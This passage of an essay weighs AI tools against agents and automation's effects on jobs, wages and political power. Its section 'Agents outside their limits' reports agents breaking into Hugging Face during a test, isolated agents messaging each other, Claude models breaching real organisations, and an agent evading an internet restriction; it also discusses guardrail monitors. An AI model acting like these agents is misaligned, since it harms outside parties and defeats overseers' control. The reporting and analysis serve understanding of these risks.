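His other reason is that an agent becomes more intelligent by choosing the data it most needs, while a tool learns from whatever data somebody gives it. Suppose an engineer wants to know, to within a degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a part fails. She needs roughly a thousand tests if she picks temperatures at random, but only ten if she starts at 500 and keeps halving the range, testing next at 250 or 750 depending on the result.

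Gwern finds the same advantage throughout machine learning. Networks do better when they can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, and which examples to train on. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human go players. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which took it into positions no human game had reached. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't be less capable than tools. An agent can always refrain from acting, so it can do anything a tool can. As he notes, the proof assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

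The learning argument has held up well, since companies now train their best models partly by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success. But it covers choices that carry very different risks. A network that chooses which part of a photograph to examine gains no power over anything outside the photograph, and one that chooses its practice games is nearly as harmless. So a system can learn as an agent in a closed environment and still be used as a tool outside it.

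In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, a DeepMind engineer, Aja Huang, read the program's moves from a screen and placed its stones on the board. By Karnofsky's definition AlphaGo was arguably a tool, because a person carried out every move. But Huang had no say in the moves, so the program displaced his judgement rather than amplifying it, even though he was in the loop.

### Where a slow person is worth the cost

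Speed justifies removing a human reviewer only where it is worth more than the errors she would catch. Suppose a reviewer costs $5 a task, one task in 1,000 goes seriously wrong, and she catches half of those errors. Over 1,000 tasks she costs $5,000 and prevents half an error on average, so she pays for herself if an error costs more than $10,000. By this estimate, she is worth hiring to check chemotherapy doses but not restaurant bookings.

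The calculation also depends on who pays for the errors. If each one costs the company $4,000 and strangers $50,000, the company saves money by dismissing the reviewer, although everyone together would be better off if she stayed. If the company were liable for the whole loss, it would save money by keeping her. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to persist. He is right that it will return whenever the machine gets faster or more reliable. In the example, if serious errors fell to one in 10,000, the reviewer would be worth her wages only where an error cost at least $100,000.

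Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thought that competition would leave the largest decisions to people. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) separates tactics from strategy. In tactical matters such as missile defence or share trading, a side that waits for human approval may lose. Strategic decisions take months or years and have higher stakes, and their aims are often unclear. A machine that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, so a leader loses little by choosing among them herself. She can also decide in advance how machines should respond in an emergency. American planners, for example, spent decades revising a nuclear strategy that allows for retaliation within minutes.

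Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the theory with Drexler and was unconvinced. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) imagines a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on how another AI carries it out, so her company has no reason to keep her. The machines could then merge into a single system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value, which Ngo reports Drexler agreed would be dangerous. Drexler expects leaders to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them. That condition gives a chief executive little protection, because shareholders can remove her. Drexler's expectation is more plausible for a head of government, because most of the people with the power to replace her would want the job themselves.

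### Bounded services

Drexler's larger proposal was to do without a general-purpose agent. He expected developers to produce a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited resources and then stopping. Together they could cover everything people want from AGI, including the development of new services.

Drexler's model case is translation, a task that ends when the system outputs the translated text. A superb translator might need to know more about history, chemistry and psychology than any human, but training that rewards both quality and efficiency would discourage it from spending computation on anything except translating. Drexler therefore argues that vast knowledge need not produce schemes for changing the world. He applies the same reasoning to improvement, arguing that services that build other services can speed up research enormously while each finished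 product stays fixed long enough for people to test it before they use it. People would say what they wanted, review proposed designs, and watch how the results performed.

Ngo objected that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing about Drexler's theory, he had to keep an overall impression of it in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services for understanding ideas and writing essays would share that work. Some service would also have to coordinate the others. It would need to understand the world broadly and follow long-term plans, which makes it look much like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

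Developments since 2019 favour Ngo's view of how AI systems would be built. The leading companies have built general models that translate, write programs and draft contracts, rather than combining thousands of specialised systems. Drexler was closer to the truth about how people would use AI, because much of what they ask of these models is still short tasks that end with an answer.

Even if Drexler's scheme worked perfectly, it would protect people mainly against loss of control. A translation service can be safe in his sense and still put translators out of work. Drexler himself lists other risks, including services that hold people's attention against their interests and criminals with better tools.

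### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, wants to train AI systems that have no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data and estimates the probability of each. The other uses these theories to answer questions, and gives its answers as probabilities.

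A Scientist AI is meant to explain what people write without imitating it. A language model trained on a thousand advertisements for a useless pill learns to write another one. A Scientist AI should instead treat the advertisements as evidence about the people who wrote them, and infer that they wanted to sell pills. Bengio and colleagues expect this to make its answers honest. They also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to that solution. They argued this from theory, without a working system to test, and in June 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build one.

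To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, like the one that kills the patient who reads it, they suggest that users ask the system what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. The system then can't choose an election forecast for its effect on voters. But the forecast may be wrong about the real election if voters read it, so users lose some accuracy in the cases where forecasts matter to people.

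Bengio and colleagues see three uses for the system: helping human scientists, helping to build still more intelligent AI safely, and acting as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm and block the action if that probability was too high. If agents take a million actions a day and 100 of them are harmful, a guardrail that catches 99% of the harmful actions lets one through. If it also blocks 1% of the harmless actions, or about 10,000 a day, only about one blocked action in a hundred is harmful. People would have to check the blocked actions or abandon them, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to raise the threshold for blocking.

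The main objection to the design is that someone could use a Scientist AI to build an agent, possibly a very capable one. They could write a program that repeatedly asks the AI which action would be most likely to achieve a goal they picked, and then performs that action. A Scientist AI may therefore be safe in itself and still make dangerous agents easier to build, unless its owners control who can question it and how.

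### Barring a combination

In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that nobody build AI systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The chapter *Engineering the future* calls most other AI systems Tool AI. An auction-bidding program is autonomous but neither general nor very intelligent, and AlphaGo is highly intelligent but only at one game. Systems with two of the properties would be legal but would need careful management. Aguirre doesn't claim that every tool is safe. He compares tools to a chainsaw and uncontrolled AGI to a pet tiger.

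Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions themselves. If a system acts alone, he thinks its makers should have to guarantee limits on what it does. By this he means that they would give a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers do for aircraft parts. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, such as a proof that an operator can always shut the system down. Programmers can now prove such things only for fairly short programs, and Aguirre hopes that AI will help them prove more. A proof that the off switch works would not have saved the factory owner in Wiener's example, because he didn't know he needed to use it.

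Aguirre admits that his proposal would delay cures for some diseases and that large job losses would still be probable. His answer to whether people can manage powerful tools at all is "maybe". He thinks waiting to build AGI is worth it because people could still do so later if someone found a safe way, whereas a catastrophe might be permanent.

Of Aguirre's three properties, intelligence and generality take a great deal of money and computing power to increase, but one programmer may be able to make an intelligent, general system autonomous in an afternoon. So a rule that permits such systems as tools but forbids them as agents has to govern what every user does with them. Aguirre's limits on computing power would ease the problem by keeping permitted systems weaker, but they would also make the tools less useful.

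### What people hand over

Since February 2025, Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. It uses Claude to sort samples of conversations into five patterns. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task and takes the result. In a "feedback loop", the user mostly reports back what happened, for example by pasting in an error message. Anthropic counts these two patterns as automation. In the other three, which it counts as augmentation, the user improves a piece of work with Claude over several rounds, asks Claude to check the user's own work, or asks it to explain something.

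In the first report, augmentation made up 57% of people's chats with Claude and automation 43%. By the report of September 2025, automation led by 49% to 47%, and directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that augmentation led again, by 52% to 45%. Businesses that build Claude into their own software use it much more for automation, which accounted for 77% of their use in the September report.

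Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *The AI Skills Shift*, used the index's data on 3,364 tasks and reported 78.7% augmentation and 21.3% automation, which they take as a challenge to the idea of AI as a job killer. But they count feedback loops, which make up 32.5% of the total, as augmentation. If these are counted as automation, as Anthropic does, automation leads by 53.8% to 46.2%. A headline figure for augmentation therefore means little unless readers know how feedback loops were classified. Either choice is defensible, since a user who pastes in error messages may be thinking hard about them or may not be reading them at all.

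The conversations also don't show what happens afterwards. A pupil's request for an explanation counts as augmentation even if she learns nothing from it. Telling Claude to translate a letter counts as automation, though it may free a lawyer to give her client better advice.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much they had led, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure. It also doesn't show what share of the important decisions Claude made. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, but as models complete longer tasks, a supervisor has fewer natural moments to step in. The rise took only six months, at a company that has publicly warned about losing control of AI, and it is the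 strongest sign so far that Gwern was right about what people do once agents work well enough.

### Agents outside their limits

In several cases in 2026, AI agents went beyond what their owners had authorised. METR reported in August that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a July test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude models had breached three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got round a restriction on its internet access and consulted an outside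 chatbot. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised scope in internal tests.

These cases are good evidence that instructions and technical barriers don't yet reliably contain capable agents, even at the companies that know them best. We can't tell from them how often agents misbehave, because the companies published the failures but didn't say how many runs went without one. The UK's AI Security Institute did publish a rate for its simulated tests. The Next Web reported in September that an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older and less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off some of Astra's safeguards.

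In all of these cases, people had given a model a task and the means to act on it. None involved an assistant that could only answer questions, so they can't show whether Karnofsky's tools would mislead their users, or whether Bengio and colleagues could train a system that wouldn't. Nobody has published a comparison in which the same models did the same tasks with a person approving each step. Such a person could have refused to let the agents attack Hugging Face, but with 1,200 agents at work, she would have had far more requests than she could read carefully.

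## Jobs, wages and political power, from 2018

An employer who no longer needs a person to approve each step can stop paying that person. Some years before AI agents became common, economists had a model of what happens to pay when many employers do this.

### Tasks that move from people to machines

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out the model in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). They treat production as a set of tasks, each of which a firm gives to labour or capital, whichever costs less. Automation moves tasks from labour to capital, and the income from those tasks moves with them. It also makes production cheaper, so people buy more, and firms then need more workers for the tasks that machines can't do. Labour also benefits when firms invent new tasks, such as running a website, and give them to people.

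Total pay is output multiplied by labour's share of it. If output is 100 and labour receives 60%, pay is 60. If automation then cuts the share to 45%, pay falls unless output rises to at least 60 ÷ 0.45, or about 133. If new tasks bring the share back up to 54%, output has to reach only about 111 to keep pay at 60.

Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about what they call "so-so" technologies, such as automated telephone menus, which are just cheap enough to replace workers but hardly better than them. If output in the numerical example rises only to 103 while workers' share falls to 45%, pay drops to about 46. A much better machine that replaces the same workers does less harm to pay because it raises output much more.

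In 2019 Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated how automation and new tasks had changed the demand for labour in the United States. From 1947 to 1987, automation reduced demand by about 0.5% a year and new tasks raised it by about as much. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced it by 0.7% a year and new tasks raised it by only half as much. They inferred these figures from changes in labour's share of income within industries, because nobody counts tasks directly.

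In the model, new tasks go to people because people are assumed to be better at them. That assumption was reasonable for looms and calculators. David Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs that did not exist in 1940. But a machine that could learn nearly any mental task could also learn the new ones, so new tasks would no longer raise the share again.

Losing tasks is also different from losing a job. According to *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026), a job disappears when too few tasks remain to fill somebody's day. The paper's cases are illustrations rather than a representative sample, but one shows that displacement is not always the more dangerous option. In Chennai, robots now clean sewers that people used to climb into, and some of the cleaners have retrained to operate the robots.

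### The Turing Trap

In his essay *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that the choice between tasks and tools is a question of power. The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person.

1. A machine that imitates a worker can be used in her place.
2. A worker whom an employer can easily replace has little bargaining power, and so gets less of what the firm earns.
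3. People who lose economic power tend to lose political power too, and then can't vote themselves a better deal.
4. A machine that lets people do something new still needs them, so they can insist on a share of the gains.

The trap is that people who reach step 3 cannot get out of it. Brynjolfsson thought that engineers, managers and governments all had too strong an incentive to prefer imitation. American law, for example, taxes wages more heavily than most income from capital.

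He also argued that imitation is unambitious. If Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, had built machines to do everything the ancient Greeks did for a living, the machines would have herded the sheep, woven the tunics and burned incense over the sick. The Greeks would have had unlimited leisure, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of what people value today comes from doing things that nobody could do before.

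The 2024 US port strike supports his claim about bargaining. Dockworkers on the east and Gulf coasts went on strike in October, and within three days employers had offered a 62% pay rise over six years. The dockworkers also wanted limits on automated cranes, and understood that they could make demands only while the ports still needed them.

Step 4 is weaker. A tractor extends what a farmer can do, and somebody has to drive it, but one driver does the work of many labourers. The driver has bargaining power, while the others had to find different work. About four in ten American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than one in fifty are now. How many workers are still needed after a tool extends what each can do depends on how much more of the product customers want once it gets cheaper, and people can eat only a limited amount of food.

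The same technology could often be used either to replace workers or to assist them. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, had a language model classify 18,797 work tasks in 124 economies by whether current technology could feasibly take over some of the labour, and how. In every country, tasks where it would only replace workers outnumbered tasks where it would only assist them. But for roughly half of the tasks where technology could take over some of the labour, both uses were feasible and neither clearly dominated. These are a model's judgements about what firms could do, though they predict which firms use AI somewhat better than older measures do. If they are roughly right, the buyers of the technology will decide whether it replaces or assists workers in about half of these tasks.

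### Expert work for more people

In a 2024 essay for the magazine Noema, Autor argued that AI could let people with moderate training do work now reserved for expensive experts. His example was the nurse practitioner, an American nurse with extra training who diagnoses patients and prescribes drugs, which only doctors used to do. With good software to guide them, many more workers might take on parts of medicine, law or programming. He thought this could rebuild a middle class that earlier computers had shrunk.

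Experiments partly supported him. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. With it, agents resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices improved by 34%, while the most experienced agents hardly improved. The assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations and passed on some of their skill.

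The objection is that the best agents' skill is then worth less. Autor himself explained why by comparing two jobs that prevent collisions. An air traffic controller earns nearly four times as much as a crossing guard because few people can do the controller's job, while almost anyone can work as a crossing guard. Children need the crossing guard just as badly. So a worker has bargaining power only if she is both needed and hard to replace with another person, whereas Brynjolfsson's argument might suggest that being needed is enough. A tool that spreads expertise makes experts easier to replace.

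In an invented example, ten lawyers each write 100 wills a year at $1,000 apiece, earning $100,000 each. Software then lets ten paralegals, who used to earn $40,000, write wills just as well, and competition halves the price. If customers now buy twice as many wills, total revenue is still $1 million, but twenty people share it and each earns $50,000. The customers and the paralegals are better off, and the lawyers have lost half their income. For the lawyers to lose nothing, customers would have to buy four times as many wills as before.

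Autor and Thompson found that accounting clerks' pay rose as software took over the easy work, but they found the opposite pattern where software took over the expert work. More people could then do the job, so employment tended to grow and pay to fall. A society might reasonably want to amplify many people at the expense of a few in this way, since doctors and lawyers are scarce and most people earn less than they do. But this works only while the paralegal is still needed alongside the software. If a customer can get a sound will by typing a request, the $50,000 is lost too.

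### People whom nobody needs

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument from workers to everybody. It argues that people could lose control of their civilisation even if every machine did what its owner asked. Most earlier writers on AI risk had feared a sudden event in which machines deceive or overpower their owners.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present.
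2. They do so partly because people vote, complain and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. AI that does the work and the thinking better and more cheaply removes the need for people.
4. Competition pushes companies and governments to use it, and those that refuse fall behind.
5. The systems then drift towards whatever else they reward, such as growth or military strength, and people can no longer pull them back.

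Businesses produce what people want because people have money to spend, most of it from working. Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If the money went elsewhere, businesses would produce for whoever received it. In a milder version of this shift, people would stay comfortable but have less economic influence each year. In a harsher one, machines would outbid them for land and energy, making necessities expensive even though the world was very rich.

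Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to culture. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. Machines that write, recommend and converse could keep such a creed going without human followers. Their closest real example is Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. Newspapers wrote about it, the articles entered later training data, and models from other companies can now reproduce the personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and this part of the argument is the most speculative.

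The argument about states is stronger because a long historical record supports it. Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and have granted schools and votes partly in return. Human soldiers can also refuse orders. In August 1991, plotters in Moscow ordered an attack on the Russian parliament, the troops would not carry it out, and the coup collapsed. The possibility of refusal is poor protection, since Chinese soldiers had fired on crowds in Beijing two years earlier, but a ruler with obedient machines would not face it.

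Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a similar case in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of online essays. They compare a state funded by AI to one funded by oil. A government with oil revenue has less reason to educate its people, since it doesn't depend on their productivity, and less reason to listen to them, since it doesn't depend on their taxes. Drago and Laine expect powerful people to treat everyone else the same way once AI produces most of the wealth. They think firms will first stop hiring for entry-level jobs, then replace people in increasingly senior ones.

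The comparison rests on a disputed finding. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those relying on oil exports were less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over more than a century and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil. Countries that strike oil may differ in other ways from those that don't. Norway found a lot of oil and stayed a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions.

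Unlike an oil state, an AI state might not need clerks, teachers or policemen, which would make the curse worse. But a published model is harder for a ruler to seize than an oil field, because anyone with suitable computers can run it. That helps citizens only if they can afford the computers and the published models are nearly as good as the best ones.

### Ownership, votes and redistribution

People can receive an income without anyone needing their work. In the earlier example, the economy had an output of 100 and total pay of 60. If AI raises output to 500 while labour's share falls to 10%, pay falls to 50 and the owners of capital receive 450. A 20% tax on the owners' income raises 90, and if the government gives that to working people, they have 140, more than twice what they had before. Making up for lost pay is easy if output grows that much, but nearly two-thirds of working people's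 income then depends on a political decision.

Kulveit and colleagues object to redistribution because it protects people from the economy by making them depend on the state, which is under pressure to stop serving them. Alaska is a small example. Since 1982 it has paid every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. In 2018 voters elected a governor who promised to restore the full dividend, but the legislature has mostly paid less than the original formula would give.

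Owning shares looks more secure than relying on a handout, because shareholders don't have to ask anybody for their dividends. But it would help few people today, since the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares. Spreading shares widely would take a large transfer of wealth, which people would have to make while they still had the power to do so. Even then, property rights hold only as long as courts and police enforce them.

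The most serious reply is that voting lets people keep political power after they stop being useful. Pensioners do hardly any paid work, yet they receive one of the largest shares of most rich countries' budgets because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on working people, most of whom expect to grow old, and that governments respect elections partly because officials and soldiers would not accept anything else. Nobody has seen a democracy in which hardly anyone works, so the example shows only that votes can protect a minority without jobs.

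AI systems that did what people asked might still not solve the problem, even though people could ask them how to avoid losing influence. A company's system serves the company's interests, and each firm might gain by dismissing its own staff even if it saw that all firms together were impoverishing their customers.

Amplification addresses these fears better than redistribution does, because it leaves people with labour they can withhold. How much better depends on how many people are still needed. In an army of a hundred officers who each direct a thousand drones, every decision still involves human judgement, but a dictator would need to win over only a hundred people instead of a hundred thousand.

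### Young workers since ChatGPT

If machines were already making people unnecessary, employment figures should show it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the closest look so far. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could in principle speed up, and compares how employment in each fifth has changed since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

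They found no general loss of jobs. Employment in their sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and basic pay hardly changed.

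To separate displacement from amplification, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's labels for how people use Claude in each occupation. A single calculation included how much of the use was automation, how much was augmentation, and how much use there was altogether. An occupation one standard deviation higher on automation had about 10% lower employment growth among the youngest workers. This association weakened with age and had almost disappeared by 50. Augmentation had no clear association with employment growth among the youngest workers, but was associated with growth of about 2.4% for workers in their forties and 1.5% for those over 50.

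This is what we would expect from Brynjolfsson's essay, and it is the best evidence yet that the distinction matters outside a laboratory. But the evidence is fragile, because the labels depend on how Anthropic classifies people who paste in error messages, and they describe users of only one product. Even if the labels are accurate, augmentation did little for the people whose position was getting worse.

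Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the 19% AI caused. In one version of their comparison, the most exposed occupations trailed the least exposed by 18 percentage points, but the gap halved when they allowed for how many workers in each occupation had degrees. Exposed jobs tend to need degrees, so education could be the real cause. Or it could be part of how AI affects jobs, because language models are good at what schools teach. The gap also looks much smaller outside ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in ADP's payroll data and 2 points in the American Community Survey, a government survey, and the 2-point gap could have been chance.

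### Whether remote work is to blame

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think economists have been too quick to blame AI for firms' preference for experienced workers. The occupations a language model can help with are mostly ones people can do from home, and rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77. Managers find it harder to train and supervise beginners they rarely see, so the move to remote work after the pandemic could also have caused this preference.

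They examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they analysed exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of hires going to juniors between occupations two standard deviations apart. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank and was often indistinguishable from chance. They also cite an estimate by Natalia Emanuel and colleagues that remote work explains 64% of the rise since 2019 in unemployment among young American graduates.

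In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work and AI are connected causes of the decline, because once firms had broken junior jobs into pieces that people could do at home, machines could do those pieces too.

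Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline after they allowed for remote work. The two teams used different records, and one defined "junior" by role while the other used age. Neither team has shown that the other is wrong. But remote work doesn't easily explain why the gap kept growing until mid-2026, or why it is linked to uses of AI that automate work in particular.

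Comparing firms avoids some of this confusion. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger looked for companies that had advertised for staff to build generative AI into their operations. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports that junior employment at these companies fell by about 9% relative to other companies within six quarters of early 2023. But companies that took up remote work were also more likely to take up AI later, so remote work may explain part of the difference.

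Several studies find little or no effect from AI. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), which reviews the dispute as of November, lists a study by Fairlie and Wu and another by the OECD that find no distinct fall in junior hiring or rise in unemployment. It also lists contrary results from Sweden and from job advertisements in 110 economies. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of young people's difficulties to a cooling economy and a long-standing mismatch of skills. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, points out in *Class of 2026* that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, although those without are much less exposed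 to AI. This is good evidence that something besides AI is contributing, but it doesn't rule out that AI has made things worse in exposed jobs.

On balance, fewer young Americans are entering occupations exposed to AI. AI probably accounts for some of the fall, but nobody yet knows whether it caused a tenth of the fall or most of it. None of this resembles a society that has stopped needing people, but a society heading that way might not look alarming at this stage. Kulveit and colleagues draw on simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages rise for years as machines take over more tasks, because the tasks left to humans become more valuable. In the simulations, wages then collapse shortly before the machines can do everything.

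The pattern by age matters for amplification even if remote work turns out to be its main cause. The experienced workers who do well with AI learned their trade in junior jobs. A firm that gives its senior staff better tools and stops hiring juniors amplifies everyone it employs, but in twenty years it may have nobody who can tell when the tools are wrong. Bainbridge reported the same worry about automated plants. Each firm can save money now by leaving training to its competitors.

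### What workers would hand over

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers considered whether they enjoyed each task and whether they might lose their job, then rated how much they would want an AI system to do the task for them completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The ratings covered 844 tasks from the workers' own jobs. Fifty-two AI specialists then judged what current systems could do.

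The average rating was above 3 ("moderately") for 46.1% of the tasks. The most common reason, given in 69% of favourable answers, was to free up time for more valuable work. But only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, so most workers were unenthusiastic about handing over most of them. In the arts, design and media, 17% of tasks scored above 3. One person in those fields wanted help with tedious workflow and "no content creation".

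Workers and specialists also rated how much human involvement each task needed, on a scale from a machine working alone to a person who must be involved throughout. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than specialists thought necessary. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership, in which person and machine do better together than either could alone. Experiments have seldom found such partnerships, so many of these workers may be hoping for something that nobody has yet built.

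Shao and colleagues also matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products might do. About 41% of the matches were to tasks that workers did not much want automated. This figure is rough because a language model did the matching from the companies' own descriptions.

The workers in the survey may not have known how capable the systems were, and some may have feared that their employers would see their answers. They also rated one task at a time. A bookkeeper may want software to take over the dullest half of her work so that she can spend that time advising clients, but her employer may instead notice that one bookkeeper can now do the work of two.

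## Whether societies can choose amplification over displacement

The bookkeeper's employer may have as little say as she does, because if his competitors replace their bookkeepers with software and he doesn't, their costs will fall and his won't. Some writers conclude that nobody can choose amplification for long. They reverse the futility claim, arguing that machines that displace people will work and that trying to do without them is futile.

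### The argument from competition

Vinge argued in 1993 that if superhuman intelligence was possible, somebody would build it, even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. Each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage, he thought, that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought safety rules would fail for the same reason, because rules strict enough to control a superhuman mind would also make it less capable than an unrestricted one, and competitors would prefer the more dangerous version.

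Vinge compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence to an avalanche, which starts with something small. He wrote that the people who set it off can choose starting conditions that make a good outcome more likely, though they may not know which conditions those are.

In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil apply the argument to tools and agents and call the choice between the two a false one. They are the founders of Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work.

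1. Every invention depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, somebody soon makes it.
2. Societies can give up a technology only if they have a good substitute or would gain little from it in the near future.
3. Machines that do whole jobs without people will bring huge gains quickly, and tools that merely assist people can't match them.
4. So somebody will build such machines, and any country that refuses them will fall far behind.

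They illustrate step 3 by comparing a vacuum cleaner with a robot that tidies rooms by itself. Even the best vacuum cleaner needs a person in each room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They accept that AI will assist workers for a while, because it can't yet replace them. They also welcome full automation, which they expect to bring great wealth and cures that lengthen billions of lives.

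### Technologies that people delayed or steered

The evidence for step 1 is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and filings for two nearly identical telephones reached the US patent office on the same day in 1876. These cases show that more than one person may solve a problem when several work on it, but not that anyone had to work on it.

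Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the technologies that distant civilisations invented independently. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago (2025) points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago replies that they could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry loads rather than pull carts. He also thinks today's AI arrived early because of choices that made little commercial sense at the time. For example, Google published the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return.

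Step 2 has more historical support. Barnett and colleagues point out that the United States could nearly stop building nuclear power stations because it had coal and gas, but nothing could replace nuclear weapons, and several countries built them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within about five years.

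Nuclear weapons are also evidence against Barnett and colleagues' view. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it now. Germany and Japan could have built one and chose not to, partly because the United States promised to defend them. Treaties and alliances limited the spread of a technology that gives an overwhelming military advantage, although they didn't stop it entirely. Barnett and colleagues could reply that nine nuclear powers were enough to change the world, and that a single country with displacing AI could sell it to all the others.

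Their treatment of human cloning is less convincing. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, which they attribute to the decades it would take for cloning to bring any advantage. Drago objects that this reasoning can't be proved wrong, because whenever people give up a technology, one can say afterwards that its advantage wasn't decisive. To test the claim, one would need to say in advance how large and how quick an advantage has to be before nobody can resist it.

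Step 4 also doesn't follow from step 3, because the law can forbid a profitable practice. Child labour was profitable, and a mill owner who gave it up alone would have lost money to competitors who didn't. In 1833 Parliament banned children under nine from most textile mills and appointed inspectors, so competitors in Britain had to follow the same rule. The law didn't apply to mills abroad, but Britain led the world in textiles and could afford the cost.

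Barnett and colleagues concede that people can delay full automation even if every step of their argument is right. They treat this as a minor point, but a generation's delay would matter to anyone who works for a living in the meantime. In an earlier article, Matthew Barnett guessed that there was a one in three chance that within 20 years wages would fall below what people need to survive, and a two in three chance that they would within 100. Drago quotes these figures and asks why someone who believes them would want to hurry. The company Barnett co-founded expects governments, investments and charity to support people whose wages have collapsed.

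### A game between two developers

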